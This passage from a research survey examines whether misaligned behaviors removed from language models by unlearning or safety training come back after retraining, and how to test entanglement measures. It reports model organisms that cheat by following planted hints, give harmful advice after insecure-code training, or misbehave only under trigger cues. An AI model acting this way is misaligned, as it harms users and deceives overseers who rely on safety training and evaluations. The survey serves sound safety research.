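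How much removed behavior returns also depends on the retraining data. After the researchers used representation misdirection to make a three-billion-parameter model forget a set of biographies, one pass over the retained biographies raised extraction strength from 0.034 to 0.058, one pass over the forgotten ones raised it to 0.075, and one pass over both raised it to 0.810. Some of this difference comes from the amount of training, because the pass over the forgotten biographies alone took only about 50 steps.

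A relearning test also needs more than one retraining budget. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tested a model that had been hardened against relearning after a deceptive behavior was removed. Retraining on ten examples left the deception rate at 2.2% and 3.3% in two runs, but after 25 examples it was 88.3%. Someone who stopped at ten would have concluded that the hardening worked.

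Relearning can be too fast to measure. In the planted-secret experiments in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, edited models needed one to three steps of training on the secret to reach a 90% probability of producing it, while the unedited model needed two. These differences are too small to rank the edits by step count. A lower learning rate would have helped.

To avoid depending on a chosen stopping point, Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, use the whole curve. At every step they take the model's error on the forget set, subtract the error it would have once fully retrained, and add up the results:

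delay = sum over steps of (error at that step − final error)

The sum is larger when relearning is slower, but also when the starting error is higher. If the excess error shrinks by a tenth at each step, the sum is ten times the starting excess error. A model that starts at 0.8 then has a delay of 8, and one that starts at 0.4 has a delay of 4, although they relearn at the same pace. Comparing relearning speeds therefore requires either models that forgot the same amount or a further division by the starting error.

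### Predicting recovery from the removal update

Relearning experiments are slow, so researchers have looked for a quantity that predicts their results. Shoaib Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an unlearned model resists relearning better the farther its weights have moved from their original values. This is plausible because retraining would have to move the weights farther to undo the change. Chen and colleagues object that this measure doesn't account for which weights moved. Random noise can change a model's weights a lot without removing any particular behavior.

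Their alternative, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap, asks whether unlearning changed the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. A weight in a network layer multiplies one input, and W is its original value. Let x_F and x_R be the typical size of that input on the forget and retain data. Each weight then gets two importance values and a record of how much it changed:

forget importance = |W| × x_F ÷ x_R

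retain importance = |W| × x_R ÷ x_F

change = (new weight − old weight)²

The gap compares these lists across all the weights, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common:

Forget-Retain Alignment Gap = cos(forget importance, change) − cos(retain importance, change)

Suppose a model has two weights of size 1. The first weight's input is 3 on forget data and 1 on retain data, and the second's is 1 on forget data and 3 on retain data. The forget importances are then 3 and ⅓, and the retain importances are ⅓ and 3. If unlearning changes only the first weight, the change has a cosine of 0.99 with the forget importances and 0.11 with the retain importances, so the gap is 0.88. If it changes only the second weight, the gap is −0.88, and if it changes both equally, the gap is zero. Doubling the size of the change doubles the distance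 but doesn't affect the gap.

This should work because the gradient for a weight contains the weight's input as a factor. If that input is zero on retain data, the gradient is also zero, so retraining on retain data should not undo the change unlearning made to the weight. The argument is weaker if the retraining data includes forgotten material, because that material activates the same inputs again.

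Chen and colleagues tested the gap under that harder condition on 30 unlearned models, covering five methods, three forget-set sizes and two model sizes. They correlated each score with the rise in extraction strength after one pass over forgotten and retained data. A score that predicts resistance well should have a strongly negative correlation with that rise. The correlation was −0.78 for the gap and −0.36 for distance. Without the six models made with their own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

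The individual results listed in the paper do not support the second comparison. Ranking the remaining 24 models by their listed distances gives −0.10, as reported. Ranking them by their listed alignment gaps gives about −0.3, and rounding in the listed values could bring that to −0.4 at most. The gap still does better than distance on these numbers, but by much less than reported.

The gap also seems mainly to separate two families of methods. Pruning changes a few weights drastically, while ordinary unlearning is "dense": it changes almost all of them slightly. Multiplied by 100, the gap was between 0.2 and 5.8 for the pruned models and never above 0.016 for the dense ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks dense methods only coarsely, and among the 18 dense models its correlation with recovery was close to zero. Of the three dense methods, negative preference optimization allowed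 the least recovery in all six comparisons, even though its gap was the lowest or tied for lowest each time, which would predict the least resistance.

The underlying idea that placement matters has better support. Chen and colleagues compared their pruning method with an older one at almost the same distance, 89 and 86. Extraction strength rose by 0.079 with theirs and by 0.173 with the older one. However, the older method had removed less to begin with, leaving extraction strength at 0.274 instead of 0.090, so the two models weren't matched on removal.

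Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure how unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to its weights. They use each weight's Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient of the model's error with respect to that weight over a set of texts. They compute it for every weight they track before and after unlearning, then divide the length of the vector of changes by the length of the original vector. For example, if the Fisher information of two weights goes from (3, 4) to (3, 1), the change has length 3 and the original has length 5, so the shift is 60%.

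Researchers used 12 methods to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, then retrained 11 of the resulting models. Models with a larger internal shift on the forget set tended to recover more accuracy (correlation 0.65), so a large shift does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone.

The amount each method removed may be a simpler explanation for much of this correlation. Three of the methods barely changed the model, with shifts of at most 0.08%, and removed almost nothing that could return. Among the five methods that removed something without ruining the model, direct preference optimization caused the largest shift, 7.6%, but lowered accuracy on the forget set by only 9%, which left little to recover. Two versions of representation misdirection lowered accuracy by 54% and 48% and recovered the most, 30 and 27 percentage points.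 The version with the smaller shift recovered more. The amount removed might predict recovery at least as well as the shift does, and testing matched models would settle the question.

TRIAGE also compares the shift on the forget set with the shift on closely related material that the model should keep. This comes closer to measuring shared machinery. But across the 12 methods, the difference between the two shifts was essentially uncorrelated (−0.13) with the difference in accuracy lost on the two sets, so Ataee and Triantafillou don't claim that the difference in shifts predicts damage.

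Another candidate measure comes from mode connectivity, the study of whether a path of low error connects two sets of weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the "barrier", or how far the error rises between the original model and the unlearned one. When Chen and colleagues computed it for language models, it was zero for all 42 models made with dense methods or with their own pruning, so it couldn't be used to rank them. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, instead study paths between pairs of unlearned models. They report that combining models along such a path improves resistance to relearning, and link the smoothness of the path to how difficult the unlearning was.

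The distance, the alignment gap and the Fisher shift all compare the model before and after unlearning, so they measure the effects of a particular removal rather than the entanglement that existed before it. Under the entanglement hypothesis, if two behaviors in one model share different amounts of machinery with useful capabilities, the same removal method should leave one easier to restore than the other. A correlation between the alignment gap and recovery would be compatible with that hypothesis or its opposite.

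The alignment gap could still be tested with the two lists of importance values used to calculate it, though Chen and colleagues didn't try this. Both lists need only the original model, so researchers could compute their similarity before removal, unlearn several bodies of knowledge by one method, and see which return fastest. The similarity is 1 when every input is equally active on forget and retain data, and 0.22 in the two-weight example.

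### Relearning in model organisms

The most detailed relearning results for dispositions come from *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, which compares two kinds of model organism. The narrow-trigger organism is the model that cheats on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint. The broad-trigger organism was trained on the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used, and it gives harmful answers to many kinds of open-ended questions. For example, it may suggest that a bored user take expired medicine.

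The difference affects which data a developer can use to remove the behavior. For the narrow organism, the researchers could write 1,000 examples in which the model sees a hint and ignores it. The broad organism has no identifiable trigger, so they used 500 general safety questions with careful answers. They then retrained every repaired model in two ways, once on the kind of data that had created the behavior and once on 6,000 ordinary reasoning problems.

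PEARL, a reinforcement learning method, starts some of the model's attempts partway through a misbehaving answer and rewards the model for recovering. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, misbehaved.

| Organism and retraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, before retraining | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Narrow, 2,000 hint-following examples | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
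| Narrow, 6,000 reasoning problems | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Broad, before retraining | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Broad, 2,000 insecure-code examples | 7.2% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| Broad, 18,000 insecure-code examples | 14.8% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

(For the broad organism, reinforcement learning and PEARL followed a short round of supervised fine-tuning.)

Supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning were about equally durable for the narrow organism, but reinforcement learning was far more durable for the broad one. PEARL performed best in every row, but it also began with the lowest rates and generated up to three times as many practice answers as ordinary reinforcement learning. The extra practice explains only part of its advantage, because when both methods generated 24 answers per question on the broad organism, the rates after 18,000 examples were 0.12% for PEARL and 1.5% for ordinary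 reinforcement learning.

The ranking also changes with the model and the retraining data. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning outlasted PEARL when the retraining data were hint-following examples. After retraining on the reasoning problems, PEARL had the lower cheating rate (4.0% against 4.5%), but supervised fine-tuning had the smaller increase (0.6 points against 2.4). With the broad organism, the reasoning problems did not bring back any misalignment, and after supervised fine-tuning they reduced it from 3.6% to 0.9%. The order of the methods mostly stayed the same across retraining learning rates, except for the narrow organism at the highest rate, where every method did badly.

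Surprisingly, the study's control for the broad organism, which had never had the behavior, picked it up faster than every repaired model in the table. The control is listed as "Base", and its starting alignment score matches that of the original model before any training on insecure code. Training it on 2,000 insecure-code examples raised its misalignment rate from 1.5% to 13.3%, and 18,000 examples raised it to 26.5%. The model repaired with supervised fine-tuning reached 13.3% only after roughly 15,000 examples, a savings of about −7.

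The repaired models had all received safety training and the control had not, and that training probably protected them against insecure code in general. The result therefore doesn't show that the removal more than erased the behavior. A better control would never have learned the misbehavior but would have gone through the same removal training. Any remaining difference in relearning speed would then come from traces of the misbehavior.

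How much misbehavior returned depended heavily on the removal method. After 18,000 insecure-code examples, models repaired from the same broad organism misbehaved at rates from 1.7% with PEARL to 25.7% with a method that trains the model to recognize its own writing. An entanglement score computed before removal would be the same for all of them, so any correlation between the score and relearning is worth checking under a second removal method.

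### How a collapsed model imitates resistance

A model may fail to regain a removed behavior simply because the removal badly damaged its general abilities. In the TRIAGE experiments, three methods cut accuracy on hazardous questions to the level of guessing but also severely damaged general knowledge. Retraining then restored at most 1.2 percentage points of the lost accuracy. Among the methods that changed the model at all, these three would have ranked as the most successful if judged on recovery alone.

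A collapsed model can still regain removed knowledge, however. Chen and colleagues made one model by deleting the largest weights and another by gradient ascent. The two were indistinguishable on their tests, each with an extraction strength of 0.033 and a capability score of zero. After one pass of retraining on the retained biographies, the first model still had an extraction strength of 0.033 and was still useless. The second model's capability score had risen to 0.596 and its extraction strength to 0.392, although the retraining data contained none of the forgotten biographies. Gradient ascent had broken the model's ability to answer questions but left much of the knowledge in place.

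Repairing a damaged model can also make a misbehavior seem to fade. One version of gradient ascent left the broad organism incoherent and misaligned 32% of the time. Its misalignment then fell to 13% after 2,000 examples of insecure code, before rising to 23% after 18,000. On Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning without a warm-up left the narrow organism cheating on 75% of questions and reduced its accuracy without hints to 25%. Training on the reasoning problems then doubled its accuracy and cut the cheating to 5%. A score based only on the change during retraining would make both failed removals look exceptionally resistant.

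A model can look resistant without any collapse if the removal did nothing. Chen and colleagues added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter model, which moved the weights almost as far as their pruning had. The model answered 58.3% of the hazardous cybersecurity questions correctly before the noise, 56.2% after it, and 53.5% after retraining on retain data. Its accuracy fell more during retraining than the pruned model's did, because the noise had removed hardly anything that could come back. The two models scored about equally on the distance measure, but the noisy one scored far lower on the alignment gap.

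Besides reporting the behavior's rate and the model's capability before and after retraining, experimenters could teach the unlearned model and the control a behavior that is new to both. If the unlearned model is also slow to learn the new behavior, general damage is probably why it relearns the old one slowly.

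## Testing behavior on changed inputs

Measuring the shift gap takes little compute because, unlike measuring savings, it requires no training after removal. But the gap depends heavily on the test inputs, and choosing them takes most of the effort.

### Choosing the inputs

A shift-gap experiment has five steps:

1. Write groups of test inputs at increasing distance from the removal data.
2. Add groups that contain cues from the data that installed the behavior, and pair each input with a copy that lacks the cue.
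3. Measure the behavior's rate on every group, in the model that has the behavior and in one that never had it.
4. Remove the behavior, using only the planned removal data.
5. Measure every group again, and subtract the rate on fresh examples of the removal kind.

In the earlier example, where the removal data contained only hints attributed to an expert, the nearest group would be new questions with expert hints. Reworded expert hints would come next, then hints attributed to someone else, then hints hidden in grading code. The farthest group might be long programming tasks with the answers stored in a file.

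Inputs containing the cues need their own groups because misbehavior is most likely to remain on inputs that resemble the installing data but not the removal data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how to pair inputs that differ only in the cue. They trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, then asked how to make a quick buck, with and without the words "in the maritime industry". When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the maritime version 4.3% of the time and never to the version without those words.

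Measuring before removal matters because the rates of the behavior on ordinary and changed prompts may already differ. Dubiński and colleagues note that in the original insecure-code experiment, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked coding. If removal cut these rates to 2% and 10%, a tenth of the original rate would remain on ordinary prompts and about 15% on coding prompts, so removal would have worked about equally well on both. If it cut them to 2% and 60%, it would have barely reduced the behavior on coding prompts.

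### Breadth and survival

How widely a disposition appears is different from whether it survives removal on inputs that the usual tests miss, though the two are easy to confuse. Breadth describes one model at one time, but measuring survival requires comparing behavior on the same inputs before and after removal. A disposition may be narrow even if no one has tried to remove it, and a broad one may disappear everywhere after a little removal training.

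*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) measures breadth as the behavior's rate outside the trained domain divided by its rate inside it. A model that misbehaves 80% of the time on medical questions and 20% elsewhere has a breadth of 0.25, and so does one with rates of 40% and 10%. The ratio therefore corrects for how strongly the training installed the behavior.

### Conditional misalignment

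Dubiński and colleagues use "conditional misalignment" for misbehavior that appears only when a prompt resembles the misaligned training data. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, either mixed with ordinary helpful conversations or followed by them, and asked the models eight questions unrelated to code. To make a prompt resemble the training data, they added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. In another experiment, the training prompts requested insecure code for teaching, and the test prompts used a similar classroom framing as the cue.

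| Model and training | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | About 0.04% | 0.41% |

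Only the last row concerns removal. The other models had no corrective training afterwards. Their results show that a disposition can be narrow enough for a standard test to miss it almost entirely, but they aren't evidence that the behavior resists removal.

After benign training, the rate was ten times higher with the cue than without it. However, three training runs with 100 answers to each of eight questions give 2,400 answers, so the comparison is between roughly ten misaligned answers and one. Benign training had removed nearly all of the behavior on both kinds of prompt. The remaining misalignment is probably real, since it was concentrated in two of the eight questions and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a stronger example from MacDiarmid and colleagues, where safety training eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on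 some tests of tool-using agents.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a complete shift-gap experiment. The researchers began with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the harmful training examples so that the misbehavior becomes tied to the instruction. Three models trained this way on reckless advice about extreme sports misbehaved 28.9% to 40.4% of the time with the instruction and almost never without it.

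Further training on 200 ordinary requests closed only part of the gap. Further training on at most 200 of the model's own answers, collected without the instruction and then paired with it, cut misbehavior under the instruction by 96% to 100%. The researchers also tried 17 other prompts, including paraphrases and indirect descriptions of a reckless character. Misbehavior on the paraphrases and indirect prompts was at most 4% on all three datasets, but some remained under a prompt that openly asked for malice.

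A small amount of removal data can close the gap if it includes the cue, but developers who don't know what was wrong with their training data may struggle to guess the cue. Dubiński and colleagues used inoculation prompting while training models to adopt Hitler's persona, instructing them to adopt an unexpected character. Some of these models later claimed to be Hitler even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A low rate with the cue also doesn't prove that the model has stopped recognizing it, since Huang and colleagues' agents could still recognize triggers they no longer acted on.

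### Why misalignment tends to be broad

Training on one harmful subject could teach a model to be harmful in general or only on that subject. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, ordinary fine-tuning produced general harmfulness. To limit the harmfulness to one subject, the researchers added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ. Such a penalty can keep a model's other answers close to the original ones while it learns the harmful task.

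The researchers compared the internal directions behind the two versions. The general direction was more efficient, reaching a lower training loss, and more stable, holding up better when they perturbed it. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in pre-training. Training may have favored the general version because pre-training had already built much of what general harmfulness needs, whereas a narrow version also has to learn where the harmful behavior should stop.

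A disposition that is stable under small perturbations could still disappear after training on a few hundred well-chosen examples meant to correct it.

Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to produce a narrower version either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice under several schedules and looked for a run that had learned the advice better while staying better aligned elsewhere. On 24 test questions, one run seemed to beat another by 14 points out of 100, but on the full set of 320, the largest such advantage was 1.5 points.

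There is also causal evidence of shared machinery. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked attention heads by how strongly each pushed the model toward misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Restoring the original model's output at the top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. The test used only nine prompts.

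However, all three datasets consisted of advice, and the sharing may not extend much beyond that. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers in differently trained models. In one model family, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. There may be several "general" versions of misalignment, each tied to a style of training data.

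### Changing the coupling directly

One experimenter intervened on entanglement by training a model underneath a frozen adapter. Entanglement here means a coupling between two traits, so that training in one brings out the other. In the first demonstration, the experimenter coupled writing in capital letters with a love of owls, using a three-billion-parameter Qwen model:

1. Train an adapter that makes the model write in capitals.
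2. Attach the adapter, freeze it, and train the model's own weights to express a love of owls.
3. Detach the adapter and train the same weights to answer normally, alternating between this step and the previous one.
4. Discard the adapter.

The resulting model behaved normally until something recreated the internal state that the adapter had produced. Either showing it example conversations in capitals or training a new capitals adapter made the owls appear. Just telling it to write in capitals did not have a strong effect.

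The experimenter then used a seven-billion-parameter model and replaced the capitals adapter with one trained on bad financial advice. With a new adapter trained on the same advice, the model preferred owls 91.7% of the time. With adapters trained on two other kinds of harmful advice, it preferred owls 64.2% and 74.2% of the time, so the owl preference was coupled partly to misalignment in general.

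The same method can weaken a coupling that already exists. The experimenter attached an adapter trained on bad medical advice and trained the model underneath it to match the original model's answers on prompts outside medicine. After five rounds, each with a new medical adapter, these were the misalignment rates when new adapters learned each kind of advice:

| New adapter's training data | Misalignment within that subject | Misalignment elsewhere | Breadth ratio |
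|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 56% → 46% | 26% → 11% | 0.46 → 0.24 |
| Financial advice | 90.3% → 91.9% | 50.9% → 26% | 0.56 → 0.28 |
| Sports advice | 89.5% → 90.8% | 21.5% → 8.9% | 0.24 → 0.10 |

The financial and sports results are the most informative because the five rounds never used adapters trained on those subjects. Both adapters taught bad advice as effectively as before, but it spread about half as far. This is good evidence that couplings between traits control breadth, at least in small models.

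The experiment didn't include an internal entanglement score, and it coupled traits with each other rather than with useful capabilities. It also didn't test whether the narrower behavior was easier to remove, which could be done by training the bad financial advice out of the original and modified models and comparing the number of steps each took.

In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), researchers train a model on documents about a fictional character with two distinct behaviors. They then fine-tune the model to show one behavior and check whether the other appears. They also run the same fine-tuning on a model that was not trained on the documents. Any experiment that claims to have created a coupling needs this control, because the second behavior might have appeared anyway.

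### Effects that fade with distance

The effects of alignment training can also fade as test inputs become less like the training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another was trained on the same number about AI systems that misbehave, and the third skipped this stage. All three then received reasoning training, but no safety training.

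The researchers tested the models at three distances from the documents:

- **Multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios.** The model that had read about good behavior scored highest and the one that had read about misbehavior scored lowest. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from a textbook, which were slightly further from the documents.
- **Chat.** The two models trained on documents scored about the same on all but two tests. On one of those two, the model that had read about misbehavior did better.
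- **Tasks for agents.** Average scores did not differ significantly among the three models.

Nobody tried to remove the effect, so the result concerns its breadth, although the reasoning training may have weakened it somewhat. The tests also differed in format and in the behavior they measured, so it is hard to attribute the fading to distance alone. An experimenter could separate these factors by asking about the same decision in all three formats.

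### How much the choice of inputs matters

The shift gap is the outcome closest to deployment risk. Measuring it doesn't require guessing who might retrain the model or with what data. It can also reveal failures that a standard test misses, if the inputs include realistic tasks and plausible cues.

Testing behavior on changed inputs is a less convincing test of an entanglement measure, because the experimenter can change the result by choosing different inputs. Shah and colleagues rewrote prompts and showed that wording strongly affects what an unlearned model reveals. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning on well-behaved examples raised misalignment mostly on the same subject as the examples, so a test on other subjects would have detected little of it.

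Surface features of the training data matter too. Li and colleagues converted advice into code, and code into advice, without changing the content. Misalignment on the usual test questions fell by about half on average in both directions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a model almost immediately. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid realignment disappeared once the researchers matched their lengths.

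Breadth is also a poor proxy for durability. In the relearning experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, the broad organism relapsed much less than the narrow one. This shows that a broad behavior needn't return quickly, but not that broad behaviors are generally easier to erase, because the retraining data differed.

Experimenters can limit the problem by choosing the input groups before computing any scores and reporting each group's scores separately. An average over all the groups would depend on how many inputs of each kind they happened to write.

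### What an entanglement measure should predict

As the two-weight model showed, overlap with useful capabilities doesn't determine the shift gap, so a score that compares a forget set with a retain set doesn't clearly predict the gap. A better candidate is a score that compares the removal data with the test inputs. If the model processes them similarly, correcting the behavior on one should correct it on the other, leaving a small gap. Similarity between the installing data and the test inputs should likewise predict breadth.

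Li and colleagues tested the prediction about breadth on six models. Before any fine-tuning, they ran each model on harmful training prompts and averaged its internal activity. They then measured each test prompt's distance from that average as 1 minus the cosine similarity. For example, if the average is (1, 0) and a test prompt produces (0.6, 0.8), the distance is 0.4.

After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. This is impressive for a score that needs only the original model, but the correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the best layer for each combination and averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts. For three of the four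 datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may have given the models more opportunity to answer harmfully.

The score failed to predict harmfulness when Li and colleagues made small changes to the questions by paraphrasing them or adding random tokens. The correlation between distance and harmfulness was between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's harmfulness scores did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75, but researchers can fit it only after the model has misbehaved.

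Zhang and colleagues found a similar link using activity measured before fine-tuning. The more a model's internal activity on a test prompt overlapped with its activity on the training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted the two. In one middle layer, overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for random directions. Similar shifts in activity don't necessarily mean similar changes in behavior, though. When they predicted alignment scores from activity on the test prompts alone, they explained 20% to 50% of the variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports partial success at predicting generalization on a task unrelated to misbehavior. The top tenth of models on a score taken before fine-tuning included 7 of the 15 that later generalized well.

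None of these studies tested whether a score predicts on which inputs a disposition survives removal. A researcher could use Gautam and colleagues' models to test this by measuring how far each of the 17 prompts is from the removal data, then checking whether more misbehavior remains on the more distant prompts. The models trained on ordinary requests would be the better choice, because those trained on the cue had almost no misbehavior left to predict.

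## Deciding whether the measure predicted the outcome

A score and an outcome can agree by luck, or because something else drives both. Researchers have already run into most of these problems when testing whether a measure computed from a trained network predicts its generalization gap, which is how much worse the network does on new examples than on its training examples. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested about 40 such measures on more than 10,000 image classifiers. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) then showed that the averages in such a study can hide cases where a measure completely fails to predict the gap.

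### Fixing the test in advance

Before the main runs, the experimenter should write down the score's formula, the layer and text position it uses, the forget and retain sets, the outcome and its thresholds, the training budget, and the result that would count as failure.

A meaningless score can look good if the experimenter chooses the layer after seeing the results. Suppose ten layers give readings that are unrelated to each other and to removal. With ten behaviors, the strongest correlation between a layer's readings and the removal outcome will typically be about 0.6, positive or negative. With 40 behaviors, it will still be about 0.3. Neighboring layers usually give similar readings, so there are fewer independent choices than layers, but every adjustable threshold or prompt adds more. The experimenter can avoid this by making all these choices on a few behaviors set aside in advance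 and leaving those behaviors out of the final test.

*Layered Mutability* (2026) fixed its decision rule in advance. It measured how much of an AI agent's changed behavior remained after someone visibly reversed the change. The result would count only if the lower end of the 95% interval was above 0.30 in both model families, and it was. Setting the rule in advance leaves little to argue about afterwards, though researchers still have to justify the 0.30 threshold.

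### Matching the models

Ideally, the models would differ only in entanglement. Jiang and colleagues trained every network until its training loss reached the same value, because otherwise the loss could have predicted the gap. The final losses still differed very slightly, and those differences had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the gap.

Some implanted behaviors take longer to learn than others, so training them all for the same number of steps leaves them appearing at different rates. Szablewski and colleagues instead adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until different versions of a behavior appeared about equally often, mostly within six percentage points of a reference version. Matching the rates is probably better for a removal experiment too, but the experimenter should record the number of training steps used to install each behavior, since differences in that number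 could also explain the results.

Two models could show a behavior equally often even though one of them has much more to undo. Wang and Bau trained a model to favor aggressive treatment for young patients, then scaled its adapter down toward zero. At 80% of full strength, the behavior was as common as before, and it fell below their threshold only at 60% or less. An experimenter can check for this difference by shrinking each adapter in steps and recording the scale at which the rate halves. It also helps to avoid behaviors that appear 100% of the time, because the rate can't go any higher even if the behavior is stronger.

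### How construction changes internal measurements

Models that behave the same way can still differ internally. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 model organisms, covering three harmless behaviors, seven training methods and two base models, and tried to detect each behavior from the model's internal activity. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The oracle's success rate at identifying the behavior varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods often changed with the behavior or the base model.

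Distillation made a large difference to detection. The researchers trained 96 more models on answers written by other models that had the behavior or were instructed to show it. When the answers came from trained organisms, the oracle identified the behavior in the new models 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in organisms trained directly. The oracle was also worse at detecting the behavior in organisms trained to bring up submarines in military discussions if their training examples were synthetic, although these organisms showed it just as often. Shuffling the order of the data had little effect, but the researchers tested this on only one behavior, which was already hard to detect.

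None of these tools measures entanglement, but many entanglement scores use the same internal activity and may be just as sensitive to the training method. The experiment therefore needs at least two installation recipes, each used to install every behavior.

Building an organism can also affect the readings by damaging the model's general abilities. Across 19 of these organisms, Wang and Bau found a correlation of 0.76 between general knowledge and how clearly the logit lens, which translates internal activity into likely words, revealed the behavior. They describe this link as only correlational, and its direction varies. In their own medical models, a related tool revealed more about a racial bias when the model had kept more of its medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias when it had kept more of its chat quality.

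Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that many public model organisms had less coherent preferences and followed instructions less well than the models they came from. In one group, 15.2% of 18,584 answers mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents. Commenters objected that some of the decline is part of the trained behavior, since a model trained to be poetic will follow precise instructions less well. Either way, experimenters should also match retained capability or treat it as a rival predictor.

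A score can also change when nothing important about the model has. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, examined the path norm, which combines the weights along every route through a network. Switching to another common optimizer changed the norm's starting value from about 100,000 to about 0.1, but barely changed the networks' accuracy on new examples. An experimenter can test an entanglement score in the same way by reinstalling a few behaviors at a slightly different learning rate. If the score varies as much between two installations of one behavior as between different behaviors, it can't reliably rank the behaviors.

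### Comparing the score with cheap rivals

An entanglement score should predict better than numbers the experimenter already has. At least six deserve a place in the comparison:

| Rival predictor | Why it might predict removal cost |
|---|---|
| Behavior's initial rate | A common behavior has further to fall |
| Training loss after installation | A low loss may mean that the model learned the behavior more firmly |
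| Number of installing steps | Longer training often makes a behavior more durable |
| Distance the weights moved during installation | A larger change may take longer to undo |
| Capability lost during installation | A damaged model may respond differently to all further training |
| Similarity between the forget and retain texts | Similar texts may produce conflicting updates whatever is inside the model |

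A simple rule can predict the outcome as well as a measure does, or better. Jiang and colleagues compared their measures with rules such as "more dropout means a smaller gap" (dropout switches off random units during training). They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. When only the amount of dropout varied, the dropout rule scored 0.97, while one of the best measures, based on how much the weights can change before the network starts making errors, scored 0.15. That measure did about as well as the rules for learning rate and weight decay, so it did have predictive value, but someone who already knew the training settings would have gained little from it in those comparisons.

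To see what the score adds, the experimenter can predict removal cost from the rival predictors alone and then with the score added, and compare the accuracy of the two predictions on behaviors not used to fit either one. Checking whether the score predicts better than each rival separately is a weaker test, because a score could do that just by combining information from several rivals.

The measure's correlation should also be compared with the highest correlation it could realistically reach. Jiang and colleagues ranked networks by their true generalization gap plus a small amount of random noise, and even this near-perfect predictor had a rank correlation of only 0.71. For removal experiments, the experimenter can estimate this ceiling by repeating each installation and removal with a new random seed. If removal difficulty in the two sets of runs correlates at 0.5, even a perfect predictor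 of each behavior's average difficulty would correlate with one set of runs at only about 0.7 (the square root of 0.5), so a correlation of 0.6 would be a very good result.

### Looking within each recipe before pooling

Suppose three behaviors installed with LoRA have entanglement scores of 1, 2 and 3, and take 300, 200 and 100 steps to remove. Three others installed by retraining all the weights have scores of 11, 12 and 13, and take 900, 800 and 700 steps. Within each training method, behaviors with higher scores take fewer steps to remove, the opposite of what the entanglement hypothesis predicts. But across all six behaviors the rank correlation is +0.54, because full retraining raised both the scores and the number of removal steps.

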